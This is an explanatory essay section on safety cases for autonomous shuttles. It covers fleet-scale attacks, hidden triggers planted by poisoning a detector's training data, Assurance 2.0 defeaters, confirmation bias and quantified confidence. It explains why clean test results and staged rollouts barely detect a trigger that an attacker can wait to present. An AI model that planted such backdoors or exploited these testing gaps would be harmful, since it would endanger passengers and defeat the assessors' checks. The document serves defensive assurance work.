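The limit of 2 in a million is an average, so very different patterns of attack can meet it. Vandals with tape and posters might cause three or four attacked demands a year. An intruder on the update server might instead take over all 100 shuttles for one day in 1,370 years. With q_a at 0.05, both patterns cause an average of one injury every five and a half years, but the intruder would cause about 250 injuries in a single day.

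The operator would presumably stop the service after the first crashes. If that took an hour, the fleet would meet about 500 demands under attack and about 25 people would be hurt. The stop command must not depend on the compromised server, or the intruder could block it.

A larger fleet makes this worse. The 2015 Jeep flaw affected 1.4 million vehicles, and an average per mile would not have shown how many of them one attacker could reach. Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude more generally that a statistical average alone is probably insufficient to define "safe enough". They would also consider whether risk moves from one group of people to another, and whether the manufacturer has dealt with specific known hazards.

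The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about how many shuttles one compromise can affect before someone stops them. Releasing new weights to five shuttles first would help catch accidental faults, which may show up in the first week. It does little against a hidden trigger, because the attacker can wait to present the trigger until every shuttle has the new weights. An isolated guard is more useful against this attack, since an intruder would have to visit each shuttle to disable its guard.

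Expanding a fleet gradually has the same limitation. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when a new type of airliner enters service, it needs enough assurance to cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, not the type's whole working life. The record of those aircraft then supports wider use. This works for accidental failures, but a trial with five shuttles may attract no attackers, while a hundred shuttles that a city depends on are a more attractive target. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that deploying shuttles as a key part of urban transport brings heavier security requirements, which early trials should already take into account.

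### Recording doubts as defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method for building and checking assurance cases, which include safety cases. Each reasoning step should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. The whole case must also be indefeasible, which requires its developers to have considered every credible doubt and to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

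A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of the case. An undercutting defeater, such as "the attack team worked only in daylight", weakens the support for a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle ignoring a pedestrian who wears a printed pattern.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe what happens to a doubt once someone has attached it to the argument:

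1. The claim it affects counts as unsupported until someone has investigated.
2. If the doubt is unfounded, the investigator refutes it with evidence or with a further defeater aimed at the doubt itself. The original claim then stands, and the record remains for later reviewers.
3. If the doubt is justified, the developers change the system or the argument.
4. If the flaw is insignificant, they can accept it explicitly as a residual doubt.

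A claim can be true even when a justified doubt leaves it unsupported. The shuttle may well be safe at night even though the attack team never tested it then.

The hidden trigger shows how an assessor might use this. The defeater reads "someone poisoned the training data before the supplier signed the weights", and the manufacturer offers its clean test results in reply. To weigh such evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures from confirmation theory, which studies how strongly evidence supports a claim. One of them, from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true and if it is false:

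weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Here C is "the detector has no trigger" and E is a clean result on about 209,000 test images. As calculated earlier, a test of this size has about a 2% chance of including a trigger that appears in 1 of 10 million images. A clean result is therefore almost as probable with such a trigger as without one, and the weight is log₁₀(1/0.98), or about 0.009. A weight of 1 would mean the evidence was ten times as probable if the claim were true as if it were false.

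Suppose instead that a laboratory examines the network's weights with a method that clears 90% of sound networks but also 20% of poisoned ones. If it clears the shuttle's detector, the weight of evidence is log₁₀(0.9/0.2), or about 0.65. That result is far better evidence than the road images, but it still doesn't refute the doubt.

The manufacturer therefore has to add the isolated guard and then decide whether it can accept the doubts that remain. For each residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely it is that accepting it was a mistake, and how bad the worst consequence would be. They class a risk above the threshold for concern as significant, and the developers must remove or reduce it. Minor risks each fall below the threshold but can add up, so they are manageable if their total stays below it. For example, ten might be acceptable when a hundred are not. Negligible risks are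 too small to matter even in large numbers.

A hidden trigger would be a significant risk without the guard, but the assessor might accept it as a minor risk if the guard is in place and the depot is secure.

Some doubts concern events outside the manufacturer's control, such as the release of a new attack tool after the shuttle's approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about the most capable general AI systems, tentatively proposes treating such doubts as a separate category and managing some of them by monitoring the safety case in operation.

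A good record makes it easier to reopen a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the reason for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that decision and how severe the effect could be. If the assessor accepted the trigger risk partly because only two people could add training images, the assessor should reconsider that risk when the supplier decides to hire a labelling contractor.

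The number of resolved defeaters is a poor measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to write confidence as x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved out of a total of y. A case at 18|20 could reach 98|100 if its developers added 80 trivial defeaters and resolved them all, even with the hidden trigger still unresolved.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

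The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to argue that a shuttle is safe may report that the attack team found no working pattern but forget to mention that the team never tested at night.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, as saying that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". According to MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, his report found that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

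Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often this happens. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, quotes Leveson's broader claim that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. That comparison can't establish the cause, because offshore drilling is dangerous however companies document it, and regulators may be more inclined to demand safety cases in dangerous industries.

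Opinions differ on how serious the bias is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that producing an untainted safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no sign of systematic bias among the assessors he knows. He adds that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in civil aviation certification and in safety-case proceedings. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that other forms of approval also depend on people who want a particular answer.

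Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the idea that developers only write them at the end of a project, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They also point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective and worth their cost. A manufacturer that abandoned safety cases would therefore have little evidence that its alternative worked better.

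Defeaters partly address this criticism. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, consider vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence against bias, and use defeaters to record that debate. However, the developers may write the list of defeaters themselves and include only doubts they can answer. The shuttle's manufacturer should therefore pay outside reviewers to build a countercase, an argument that the shuttle is unsafe, and let them choose which evidence to request.

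Evidence that this helps is limited. Bloomfield and Rushby report that engineers successfully applied a related method to the machine-protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The method tries to refute every reason why a system might be unsafe. This example shows that the method is practical on a large system, but not that it prevents accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the explicit use of defeaters is new and needs further evaluation.

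### Whether numbers for attacks mean anything

A sceptic could accept the argument about defeaters and still object that the attack calculation is spurious. Nobody knows a, and q_a depends on an unknown attacker, so a result of "2 in a million" looks much more precise than it is. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate even quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

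Past results give reason to doubt methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the methods' inventors had published and got implausible results from all 12.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own early method had a similar problem because it multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the shuttle's five premises, the product is 77%. If the manufacturer deletes the continuity premise, the product rises to 81%, although the argument is now worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this effect and relied on human judgement to correct it, but in August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use. Its replacement, in Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance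 2.0 Arguments*, accounts for how much the supporting claims depend on one another.

This criticism applies less to the attack-share formula, because the formula doesn't calculate anyone's confidence or predict how many attacks will occur. Some of its results also hold even when the inputs are badly wrong. If defeating the guard makes harm ten times as likely during an attack, the limit on attacked demands falls about tenfold for any T and q_n, provided q_n is below T and much smaller than q_a. That is a sound reason to spend money on isolating the guard, even if the other numbers in the illustration are wrong.

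An assessor should reject the calculation if the manufacturer inserts a guessed attack rate and reports that the total risk is below T. The calculation is more useful as a condition agreed before the shuttles enter service. If investigators later find that one shuttle carried passengers for an hour with altered weights, the fleet has exceeded its allowance for the year. The manufacturer should then withdraw the safety claim until it knows how the attacker got in and whether the other 99 shuttles are affected.
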